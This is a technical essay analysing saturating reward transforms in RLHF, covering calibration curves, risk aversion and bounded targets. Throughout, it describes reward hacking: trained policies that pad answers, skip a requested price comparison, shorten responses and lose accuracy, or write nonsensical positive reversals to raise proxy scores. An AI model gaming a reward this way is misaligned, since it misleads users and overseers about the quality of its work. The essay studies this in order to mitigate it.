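# Do saturating reward transforms work as risk aversion or as bounded targets?

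## Reward models, overoptimization and the transforms at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human preferences that are hard to state as rules. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then shifts the language model, called the policy, towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is an imperfect proxy for quality, so a policy can raise it without writing better responses. One family of remedies leaves the reward model unchanged but passes each score through a saturating reward transform before it is used in training. Such a transform is an increasing function whose slope falls towards zero at high scores. Why it might help depends on what the scores mean and how training uses them.

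### Where the scores come from

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2026) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, the model gives every item a latent strength p > 0 and puts the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r gives, for two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x,

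P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of five points over 99%. To fit the scores, engineers usually take a language model, attach an output layer that returns a single number, and train the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the annotators' comparisons. Even after this training, the reward model in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scored the preferred response higher in only about 70% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

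That loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so both sets of scores fit the data equally well. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law is therefore not comparable to a score of 3 for a poem. The spacing of scores also varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024), a paper on adapting training to how a model will later generate its answers, scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank differed from prompt to prompt.

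The arbitrary shift does no harm when training on raw scores, because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change how the responses compare. But Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear function of the score is sensitive to the shift, which determines whether a prompt's responses land on the steep or flat part of the curve. One therefore subtracts a prompt-specific reference score, r_ref(x), before applying the curve, which gives the centred score z = r − r_ref.

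### The objective and its exact solution

Let π0 be the base model, the language model as it stands before this stage of training, and let u be the reward transform (u(r) = r if there is none). Training looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[u(r(x, y))] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π0) is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy π. It is zero when π matches the base model π0 and grows as π moves away from it. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

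This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(u(r(y))/β) / Z,

where Z is the number, one per prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives u(r(y)) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. (Notation varies: Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove the same result with β standing for the reciprocal.)

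In the solution, the odds of y₁ against y₂ are the base model's odds multiplied by exp((u(r(y₁)) − u(r(y₂)))/β). With raw scores and β = 1, a 2.3-point lead multiplies the odds by about ten. Halving β raises that factor to about a hundred. As β decreases, these reweighted distributions trace the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which is why *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a study of mitigating reward hacking when a model generates its answers, describes them as the target of many reinforcement learning methods. Real training runs may miss that target.

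### Overoptimization

Fu and colleagues give an example of what their policy produced after training on the raw score. Asked to help compare the price of a trip to the Caribbean with the price of a trip to Las Vegas, it described beaches, snorkelling, spa services and horseback riding at length but never compared the prices. Wang and colleagues tracked two similar habits, formatting answers as lists and responding to sensitive questions with advice to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Lists and referrals are often appropriate, but if the reward model scores them highly whether or not they serve the question, training makes them more common everywhere.

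Overoptimization means that further training raises the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term only when true quality falls, but the extra training has also failed to help when quality stalls. True quality, V, is what the score should measure. Researchers don't observe it directly at scale, so they use a stand-in, commonly a much larger "gold" reward model that replaces the human annotators. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them.

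In domains where a program can check the answers, the reward score can diverge sharply from actual correctness. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a run whose reward was the raw output of a learned critic, a network that estimates how likely a response is to succeed. A critic is a different kind of scorer from a Bradley-Terry model but has the same weakness. By step 100, the gap between the average score and the policy's actual accuracy had grown from 0.19 to 0.70. Responses had become 73% shorter, and accuracy on held-out problems had dropped 17 points.

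*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) mentions two distinct causes of overoptimization. Reward models are poorly calibrated at high scores, so some of the base model's own top-scoring responses are scored too high. And as the policy changes, it generates text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the scores for that text may mean very little. In both cases, the error that matters is overestimation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives bounds in which the policy that is optimal for the proxy can still gain true reward, but the proxy's overestimation reduces the gain.

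### The calibration curve

For the first of these causes there is an exact account. Fix a prompt, collect all the base model's responses that receive the score s, and average their true quality. The result, as a function of s, is the calibration curve:

g(s) = E[V(y) given r(y) = s], with y drawn from π0.

g would rise across the whole range of scores if the reward model were reliable. If the highest scores went mostly to padded responses, g would rise, level off, and perhaps fall.

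The curve matters because of a property of the exact solution. The factor exp(u(r(y))/β) depends on a response only through its score, so two responses with the same score get the same factor. Suppose that, of the base model's responses scoring 4 on some prompt, 30% are padded and 70% are sound. Training may make responses at that level fifty times as common, but 30% of them will still be padded. It can move probability between score levels and cannot touch the mix within one. It follows that

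E[V] under π* = Σ_s π*(r = s) · g(s),

that is, expected true quality is the average of g over the scores the trained policy obtains. The base model and the reward model fix g between them. The transform and β decide only how much probability each score level receives.

In the exact solution, more training pressure shifts weight towards higher scores, so it can lower true quality only if g decreases somewhere.

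Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a stylised case in which there may be little warning of overoptimization. The base model almost always gives a good answer, with true quality 0 and score 0. With small probability ε it gives a bad one, with true quality −1, to which the judge mistakenly assigns a positive score. If ε is 1%, the mistaken score is 1 and β is 0.1, the judge's mean squared error on base-model responses is only 0.04, and a reviewer who reads fifty of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad answer. Yet g falls from 0 to −1 between the two score levels, and the exact solution multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^10, about 22,000, so the trained policy gives bad answers more than 99% of the time. Good average agreement on the base model's samples does not prevent this, because training can make answers that are rare in those samples common.

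The identity holds for each prompt separately. A curve pooled over many prompts can shift even under the exact solution, because Z differs between prompts, so training changes which prompts the responses at a given score come from.

Real training can break the property more seriously. The exact solution adjusts each response separately, whereas a gradient step on a neural network changes groups of related responses together, and those groups can differ in ways the score ignores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for experiments with gold reward models, reports that different optimization methods use KL divergence very differently, and that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without increasing the proxy or gold score. The exact solution makes no such changes. They can alter the mix of responses at a given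 score, in which case a curve measured on the base model no longer describes the trained model. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their work by computing the reweighted distribution directly on responses sampled from the base model, without gradient training of the policy.

How badly ordinary training breaks the property probably depends on the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a judge built to report its own confidence, and checked the judge against an answer key on all 25,600 responses the policy produced during training. The judge's probabilities differed from the observed rate of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge, and the gap between average reward and true accuracy hardly changed over 100 steps. The run was short and used questions with known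 answers, but it shows that drift in the policy need not make a score unreliable.

### Four ways to pass the score on

The simplest choice is to use the raw score, u = r, so an extra point is worth the same at high scores as at low ones.

A hard cap, u = min(r, c), equals the reward up to c and stays constant above it. Fu and colleagues tried a cap of 5.0. A single cap for all prompts is still affected by arbitrary shifts in reward between prompts, since 5.0 may be unreachable on one prompt and common on another.

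The log-sigmoid-centred transform (LSC) of Wang and colleagues is u = log σ(z). Its curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1 well below the reference score. The slope falls to one half at the reference, and above it the curve flattens as it approaches but never reaches its upper bound of zero. For helpfulness, they set the reference at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the base model's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". They derive the formula from the goal of sampling responses that a judge would prefer to the reference.

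Preference as Reward (PAR), from Fu and colleagues, drops the logarithm and uses u = σ(z). By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(z) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference, so LSC with the same single reference is the logarithm of that estimate. PAR uses ordinary responses from the base model as references, ten per prompt by default, and averages σ(z) over them to get u. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at the reference, where its slope is one quarter. It flattens towards one above the reference and towards zero below it.

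The odds factors show how each shape changes the exact solution. The table uses β = 1, a single reference score and, for comparability, a cap at that reference.

| Transform | u | Slope in z | Odds factor for a response at z = −2 against one at −4 | Odds factor for a response at z = 4 against one at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Hard cap | min(r, c), c = r_ref | 1 below c, 0 above | 7.39 | 1 |
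| LSC | log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | 6.63 | 1.11 |
| PAR | σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 1.11 | 1.11 |

LSC and PAR are almost the same curve above the reference. Below it, LSC still greatly increases the reward when a very poor response becomes a merely poor one, while PAR barely increases it.

These factors depend on β as much as on the curve, since only u/β enters the solution. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005. With that coefficient, the difference in PAR between z = 2 and z = 4, about 0.10, becomes an exponent of about 20, and the exact solution would favour the higher score by a factor of about 600 million. A one-epoch run presumably ends far short of that, but whether a curve is effectively flat still depends on the KL penalty used with it.

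The flattening can be interpreted in two ways. One is to treat u as a utility function in the economist's sense. Where the curve bends downwards, a policy whose scores vary widely gets less reward on average than one with the same average score and less variation, so training favors less variation. The other is to consider only the top of the curve, where a higher score adds little or no reward and training has little reason to pursue it. Both interpretations can be true of the same formula, but they lead to different predictions. If the benefit comes from risk aversion, the curve should narrow the distribution of scores, and the benefit should not depend on whether the reward model errs at high scores. If it comes from the bounded target, it should depend on where saturation begins relative to the score at which g stops rising, and it should disappear if g keeps rising over the whole range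 of scores.

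## Risk aversion: penalising spread in the scores of sampled responses

Economists call a person risk averse if they value an uncertain payoff less than receiving its average for certain. Rasmusen (2003), in *Lecture Notes on Risk, G601 Industrial Organization*, writes this condition as E[v(c)] < v(E[c]), where c is uncertain consumption and v is a utility function. If the utility function is a reward transform u, the uncertain payoff is R, the score of a response sampled from the policy.

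### What curvature charges for spread

Jensen's inequality links the shape of a curve to risk. If a curve bends downwards throughout, its average value at several points is lower than its value at the average point.

Suppose we train two policies with LSC. One always produces a centred score of 1. The other produces −1 or 3 with equal probability, so it also averages 1. The steady policy receives a reward of log σ(1) = −0.31. The variable policy receives −1.31 half the time and −0.05 the other half, an average of −0.68. A policy that always scored 0.02 would receive the same average reward. Economists call 0.02 the variable policy's certainty equivalent. The gap between that and its average score is 0.98, which they call the risk premium, and it measures how much LSC penalises the spread in this policy's scores.

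For small spreads there is a general formula. Let R have mean m and variance s². Expanding u around m gives

u(R) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(R − m) + ½u″(m)(R − m)².

The deviations R − m average zero, so taking the average removes the middle term:

E[u(R)] ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m)s².

Where the curve bends downwards, u″ is negative and the second term is a loss. Dividing the loss by the slope u′(m) converts it from units of reward into score points, so the risk premium is about half the variance times −u″(m)/u′(m). *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) proposed this ratio as a measure of risk aversion. It is usually called the Arrow-Pratt measure because the economist Kenneth Arrow also developed it. For LSC at z = 1, the ratio is 0.73. If the variable policy scored 0.5 or 1.5, its variance would be 0.25 and the formula would give a premium of 0.091, close to the exact figure of 0.088.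 For scores of −1 and 3, the formula gives 1.46 but the exact premium is 0.98, so the formula is inaccurate when the spread is wide.

For LSC, the measure is σ(z), which rises from zero to one. For PAR, it is 2σ(z) − 1, which is negative below the reference score.

| Centred score z | LSC: −u″/u′ | LSC: u″ | PAR: −u″/u′ | PAR: u″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.105 | −0.76 | +0.080 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |
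| 2 | 0.88 | −0.105 | 0.76 | −0.080 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.018 | 0.96 | −0.017 |

PAR therefore penalises spread only above the reference. The curve bends upwards below it, so a policy that scores −3 or 1 with equal probability earns more on average (0.39) than one that always scores −1 (0.27). PAR draws its reference responses from the base model, so at the start of training a large share of responses probably lies on the part of the curve that rewards spread.

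The table includes u″ because the Arrow-Pratt measure ignores the scale of the utility function. Economists can ignore scale because multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change any choice between gambles. In training with a KL penalty, however, scale matters because the exact solution contains u/β. LSC's Arrow-Pratt measure is at its highest in the table at z = 4, but its curvature there is only −0.018, which hardly narrows the distribution of scores unless β is very small.

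### Two reasons for a curve to bend

A concave utility function doesn't by itself show that someone dislikes risk. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, give the example of someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The lottery averages four oranges, so this person is risk averse by Pratt's definition. But suppose that going from no oranges to three matters as much to the person as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then worth half as much as eight, so the declining value of additional oranges explains the indifference without any dislike of risk.

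To separate the two factors, Dyer and Sarin use a second function, v(x), whose differences measure how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to another. Its own curvature, −v″/v′, measures how fast additional units lose value. Treating utility as a function of this value, u(x) = w(v(x)), they obtain

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · (−w″/w′).

The left side is Pratt's measure. The first term on the right measures diminishing value, and the second measures aversion to risk itself. The terms can have opposite signs. For example, someone who values x at √x but judges gambles by their average x has a Pratt measure of zero. They must be applying w(v) = v², which favours risk and cancels the diminishing value.

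Bell and Raiffa pose the same problem with money in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988). A person is indifferent between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $0 or $5,000, and so values the gamble at $1,000 less than its average payoff of $2,500. Part of that gap may come from feeling that the first $2,500 is worth far more than the second. The rest would come from nervousness about the gamble, which Bell and Raiffa call intrinsic risk aversion.

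Decision theorists have disagreed about whether the second part should exist. As Dyer and Sarin recount, John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk, so nobody can derive from them how a person should treat it. Bell and Raiffa argued that the two functions may differ, but that a rational person's aversion to risk, measured against value, should be the same at every level of value. There is some evidence that risk attitude and strength of preference differ in practice. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, measured both in two consecutive years and found that they were distinct.

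The same decomposition applies to a reward transform, with the calibration curve g replacing v. The proxy score corresponds to the number of oranges, and g gives the average quality at each score. If g flattens and u has the same shape, w is a straight line. Training then maximises average quality, less the KL penalty, and is neutral towards risk in quality even though u is concave in the score. If g is a straight line, the first term is zero and all the curvature of u is aversion to variation in quality. The transform has the same formula in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring g.

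The analogy with risk aversion is limited because excellent and harmful responses can receive the same score. No transform changes the proportion of each at a given score, so none can reduce the risk that a response with that score is harmful.

### Why a policy has any spread at all

The person in the orange example can't choose to receive eight oranges, because the lottery determines the number. But when a language model answers a fixed prompt, the randomness comes from its own sampling, and training can remove that randomness.

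With no KL penalty and no limit on the form of the policy, expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, because expected reward is an average of the responses' rewards weighted by their probabilities. A strictly increasing transform doesn't change which response scores highest, so LSC, PAR and the raw score all have the same optimum. At that optimum, the scores of sampled responses have no spread for risk aversion to penalise.

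Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, is also unaffected by strictly increasing transforms of the score. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of selecting a response y as n · C(y)^(n−1) · π(y), where C(y) is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than y. This formula depends on the scores only through their ranks, which a strictly increasing transform preserves. A hard cap can change which response wins because it creates ties. The invariance also holds only when there is a single score. With two reward models, a response scoring 3 and −1 has the same raw total as one scoring 1 and 1, but after LSC is applied to each score, the totals are −1.36 and −0.63, so the balanced response wins.

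Risk aversion therefore matters only if something keeps the policy's scores spread out. The most familiar cause is the KL penalty. A policy that always gives one response y has a divergence of −log π0(y) from the base model. If the base model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of about one half, always giving that answer means a divergence of about 139 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Few gains in score are large enough to outweigh the penalty for that, so the trained policy keeps many responses with different scores, and the transform affects how probability is distributed among them.

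A second source is that the same parameters serve every prompt. Suppose the centred score is zero on two prompts, and compare two possible updates. The first raises the score to 1 on both prompts. The second raises it to 3 on one prompt and lowers it to −1 on the other. The average raw score is 1 after either update, but LSC gives the first an average reward of −0.31 and the second −0.68. This spread is between prompts, so it would remain even if the policy always gave the same response to a given prompt.

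The third source of spread is noisy grading. If a judge grades the same response differently each time, the training code transforms each grade separately, and curvature penalises responses whose grades vary. A response graded 0 or 4 with equal probability earns −0.36 on average under LSC, while one always graded 1.5 earns −0.20, despite its lower average grade. The transform can therefore change which response is best even with no KL penalty. A typical reward model, however, returns the same number every time it scores a given response. That number may be badly wrong, but the error doesn't appear as spread, so transforming the number adds no aversion to the reward model's uncertainty.

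### What narrowing costs: a Gaussian case

When the KL penalty is the source of spread, the exact solution gives the price of reducing it. Suppose that the base model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the transform is

u = r − (a/2)r², with a > 0.

The constant a sets the strength of the bend, since u″ = −a everywhere. The exact solution multiplies the base density, proportional to exp(−r²/2), by exp(u/β). Adding the exponents gives

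−½(1 + a/β)r² + r/β,

which is the exponent of another normal distribution. Its variance is 1/(1 + a/β) = β/(β + a), and its mean is that variance times 1/β, or 1/(β + a).

With the raw score, a = 0, so training moves the mean up to 1/β and leaves the variance at 1. The bend in the quadratic transform narrows the distribution and reduces how far it moves.

The exact solution reweights responses by score alone, so the KL divergence between the two score distributions equals the divergence between the policies themselves. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², measured against the base, it is

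KL = ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

With β = a = 0.5, the trained scores have mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the KL divergence is ½(1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.69), or about 0.60 nats. Training on the raw score with β = 1 reaches the same mean with a divergence of 0.50 nats. The extra 0.10 nats comes from narrowing the spread. Narrowing always adds divergence, because s² − 1 − ln s² is above zero for any variance s² other than 1.

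If g is a straight line, average quality depends only on the average score, so reducing the spread has no benefit. Using the full 0.60 nats for raw-score training instead would give a mean of 1.09, so the risk-averse policy loses more than 8% of the available improvement.

If g is concave, narrowing the spread of scores can raise average quality. Let g(r) = r − (c/2)r², whose average is m − (c/2)(m² + s²). At 0.60 nats, average quality is 1.09 − 1.10c under the raw policy and 1 − 0.75c under the narrower one, so the narrower policy is better when c exceeds about 0.27. It is better only because each additional score point adds less quality, which is the diminishing value in the orange example. A trainer with no aversion to risk in quality would therefore choose it too.

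A fair test of risk aversion also has to compare policies at equal KL divergence from the base model. With β fixed at 0.5, optimizing the raw score gives a mean score of 2 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, while optimizing the quadratic gives a mean of 1 and 0.60 nats. If the raw-score policy shows more overoptimization, the reason may be that it moved further from the base model, which a higher β would have limited without any transform.

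The quadratic is a convenient way to illustrate the effect of curvature, but it doesn't reproduce LSC or PAR, which never fall as the score rises. The quadratic peaks at r = 1/a and then falls. With a = 0.5, the peak is at r = 2, and about 8% of the trained policy's scores are higher than that.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Some researchers have built risk aversion into fine-tuning without a saturating transform. They usually use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score among the lowest-scoring fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α limits the average to a more extreme tail.

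CVaR favours a narrower spread of scores by construction. In the Gaussian case at 0.60 nats, the worst fifth of scores averages 0.01 for the narrower policy and −0.31 for the raw one, whatever the shape of g, so a higher CVaR on the proxy score is not evidence of better quality.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to three tasks: completing movie reviews with positive sentiment, and continuing passages from two collections of online text without toxicity. Their main model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In each iteration, the model completed a batch of prompts and a reward model scored the completions. Early in training, the algorithm updated the policy on the whole batch, so that the policy could also learn from successes. It then gradually narrowed the updates to the lowest-scoring fraction α. They compared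 the result with ordinary RLHF.

On the movie-review prompts with the most negative sentiment, ordinary RLHF reached an average sentiment score of −1.16 and the risk-averse version reached −0.44. The standard deviations over three training seeds were 0.37 and 0.51, so that gap is suggestive at best. The toxicity results varied less. On the hardest prompts, the non-toxicity score rose with risk aversion from 1.69 to 2.06 on one collection and from 2.56 to 2.83 on the other, with standard deviations below 0.1. In one run on movie reviews with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the sentiment score also rose, from −1.51 to −1.11.

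Risk aversion in the economist's sense probably doesn't explain these gains. The algorithm ranks completions of many different prompts together and discards all but the lowest-scoring ones. These come disproportionately from hard prompts, so hard prompts get more of the training. The reported tail likewise consists of the worst prompts, and doesn't measure how widely scores vary between samples for one prompt. At a given KL divergence, a risk-averse policy should also have a lower average reward in exchange for its safer tail, but here the average improved. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced α from 0.4 to 0.2 on the movie reviews, the average reward over 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Both changes fit a policy that trained harder on prompts with room for improvement and moved further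 from ordinary text as a result.

Higher scores also don't establish that the writing is better. One test prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and ended mid-sentence with "The acting". The risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic, then moved on to how much it had learned in college. This completion scored +0.69, while the one from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50. A sentiment classifier gives the reversal a high score whether or not it makes sense. The main evaluation relied on such classifiers, together with perplexity and counts of distinct phrases. Chaudhary and colleagues checked that the policy wasn't repeating a word like "great" to raise its score, which rules out one crude exploit, but they had no independent judge of quality and so did not measure overoptimization.

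In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the definition of risk aversion used here. They apply CVaR to each prompt separately, averaging each response's score minus its KL penalty over the worst responses that the policy samples for that prompt. They also train one policy to cover a range of risk levels. A small network takes α as input and mixes five sets of additional attention parameters, which add about 1% to the model's size. Training uses α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the user can later choose any value in between.

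Their algorithm uses an equivalent formula for CVaR, the maximum over a threshold η of

η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)],

where Z is the penalised score. For a fixed η, an outcome below the threshold earns 1/α for each additional point, and an outcome above it earns nothing more. That is the shape of a hard cap. The difference is that the best η is the α-quantile of the policy's own outcomes, so as the policy improves, the cap rises with it. A target that moves up in this way sets no level at which a higher score stops paying, and training can push the whole distribution into a region where the reward model overestimates quality.

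In the main experiments, which used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, the adjustable policy did nearly as well as policies trained for a single risk level. One task used a harmfulness model to score safety, with higher scores for safer responses. Over the worst 20% of outcomes, the adjustable policy averaged 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a policy trained for that risk level and −2.83 for the base model.

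The fixed-level policies that Liu and colleagues trained as baselines with the earlier method are better evidence on the present question. If risk aversion improves the worst outcomes but lowers average performance, a policy trained at α = 0.1 should do better than one trained at α = 0.9 on the worst 20% of outcomes, and worse on the worst 80%, where the mean is close to the overall average.

| Task (higher is better) | Trained at α = 0.1: worst 20% | Trained at α = 0.9: worst 20% | Trained at α = 0.1: worst 80% | Trained at α = 0.9: worst 80% |
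|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

The tail improved in all three tasks. Only the movie-review task showed the expected trade-off, and the difference of 0.10 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 over five seeds. On the safety task, the more risk-averse policy was better on both measures. Either the trade-off is slight in these tasks or, more likely, concentrating on bad outcomes helped the optimizer in ways that the exact solution does not account for.

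Liu and colleagues had an independent judge, the much larger language model Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10, and counted how often each baseline beat the adjustable policy. On the safety task at α = 0.2, the policy trained for that level won 56% of comparisons, and the base model won none. The gains over the base model are therefore unlikely to exist only on the training score. But the comparison can't show whether risk aversion delays or prevents overoptimization, because it includes no policy trained with ordinary, risk-neutral RLHF and covers only finished policies, without tracking how the judge's ratings change as the proxy score rises. Liu and colleagues also name reward hacking as a remaining danger of optimizing against a learned proxy.

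### The opposite attitude to spread

If aversion to spread were what made fine-tuning work well, an objective that favours spread ought to do harm. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trained with such an objective and got better results on mathematics problems. For each prompt it is

(1/k) · log E[exp(k · r)].

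(They write β for k.) The formula approaches the average reward as k approaches zero, and the maximum as k grows. Negative values of k would make it risk averse, and it would approach the minimum as k becomes more negative. The exponential has a constant Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion, equal to −k.

They first demonstrate its purpose on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earns 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated around a lesser peak that earns 0.6. Runs trained on the average reward stayed at 0.6, while runs with k of 4 or more found the best action. An update on the average reward can even lower the probability of the best action if the policy rarely tries it and a mediocre action already scores above average.

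In the language model experiments, they rewarded correct final answers and compared the method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. The main gains were in pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while single-attempt accuracy hardly changed (21.4% to 21.3%). For Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@32 rose from 48.1% to 53.1% and single-attempt accuracy from 27.7% to 30.3%.

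The label "risk-seeking" needs some care here, because these rewards take only two values. Any increasing transform of a reward that is either 0 or 1 just moves and stretches the two values, so it can't express an attitude to risk. The effect comes from the logarithm, which the objective applies after averaging over responses. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the objective for that prompt is

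(1/k) · log(1 + p(e^k − 1)),

which is concave in p. With k = 2, the setting that Jiang and colleagues recommend, a small gain in accuracy on a prompt that the model almost never solves counts 7.4 times as much as the same gain on one that it almost always solves. The objective is risk-seeking over responses and, in the same formula, favours evenness across prompts. In practice it shifts training towards hard prompts, much as the batch selection of Chaudhary and colleagues does under the opposite label.

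Ordinary KL-penalised training is also risk-seeking in one respect. At the exact solution, its objective has the value β log Z, which for a raw score is β · log E[exp(r/β)], with the expectation taken over the base model's responses. This is the exponential formula with k = 1/β. If the base scores on a prompt are normal with mean μ and variance s², the value is μ + s²/(2β), so of two prompts with the same average score, the one with the wider spread has the higher value. The high scores that training exploits are real successes when a program checks the answers correctly, but some are overestimates when they come from a learned reward model.

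## Bounded targets: removing the reward for pushing a score further

A bounded target works on single responses, however widely a policy's scores vary. Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often, and one scores a tenth of a point higher. How strongly training favours the higher one depends on how much extra reward the transform gives for that tenth. Where the transform is flat, both responses get the same reward, so training favours neither.

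### The slope sets the push

In the exact solution, the odds of a response scoring r + δ against one scoring r are the base model's odds multiplied by exp((u(r + δ) − u(r))/β). For a small δ the difference in reward is about u′(r)δ, so training shifts the log-odds by

u′(r)/β per point of score.

With raw scores, this rate is 1/β at every score. At β = 0.1, an extra tenth of a point multiplies the odds by 2.7, whether the score rises from 2 to 2.1 or from 20 to 20.1. Under LSC, the same increase multiplies the odds by 1.65 at the reference score, by 1.13 two points above it and by 1.02 four points above it.

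Working against this push is the rarity of high scores. Suppose again that the base model's scores on a prompt are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of their density falls at a rate of r per point, so the trained policy's most common score is where the two rates balance:

u′(r)/β = r.

With raw scores, the balance point is r = 1/β. For LSC, it is the numerical solution of σ(r_ref − r) = βr. In the table, r_ref is 1.04, the 85th percentile of these scores, and the hard cap is set at the same value.

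| β | Raw score: most common score | Raw score: KL in nats | LSC: most common score | LSC: KL in nats | Hard cap: most common score | Hard cap: KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 2.27 | 2.9 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.17 | 9.4 | 1.04 | 1.9 |

Each tenfold cut in β moves the raw-score policy ten times as far from the base model's average, because the raw objective always rewards a higher score. The same cut moves the LSC policy by less than two points and leaves the capped policy's most common score at the cap. The last raw-score row is only an illustration, since no base model produces responses a hundred standard deviations above its average.

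### A cap and an asymptote are different targets

Training multiplies the probability of every response above a hard cap by the same factor, so the trained policy keeps the base model's proportions among those responses. For example, if the base model produces responses that score 2 fifty times as often as responses that score 3, so does the trained policy. Training makes the group above the cap more common and responses below the cap less common overall.

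LSC always gives more reward for a higher score. The reward left to gain above a centred score z is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.69 at the reference and 0.018 four points above it. Training can therefore favour even an infinitely high score over one at the reference by a factor of at most 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. For a score four points above the reference, the limit is 1.02 at β = 1, 1.2 at β = 0.1 and only about 6 even at β = 0.01.

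Some training algorithms erase the distinction between small and large gains. GRPO, in its usual form, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two responses at z = 4 and z = 6, LSC gives rewards of −0.018 and −0.002. After the division they become −1 and +1, as they would with raw scores. Two responses above a hard cap earn identical rewards, so rescaling cannot separate them. An asymptotic target therefore needs an algorithm that preserves the size of reward differences.

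Without the KL penalty, LSC still favours the single top-scoring response, as raw scores do, whereas under a cap, any policy whose responses all score above the cap is equally good.

### Deriving LSC from a target

Wang and colleagues did not arrive at their curve by looking for one that flattens. They began by treating quality as a yes-or-no matter. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. The aim of training is then to sample from the base model's responses on the condition that they are good, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution:

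π0(y given G = 1) = π0(y) · P(G = 1 given y) / P(G = 1).

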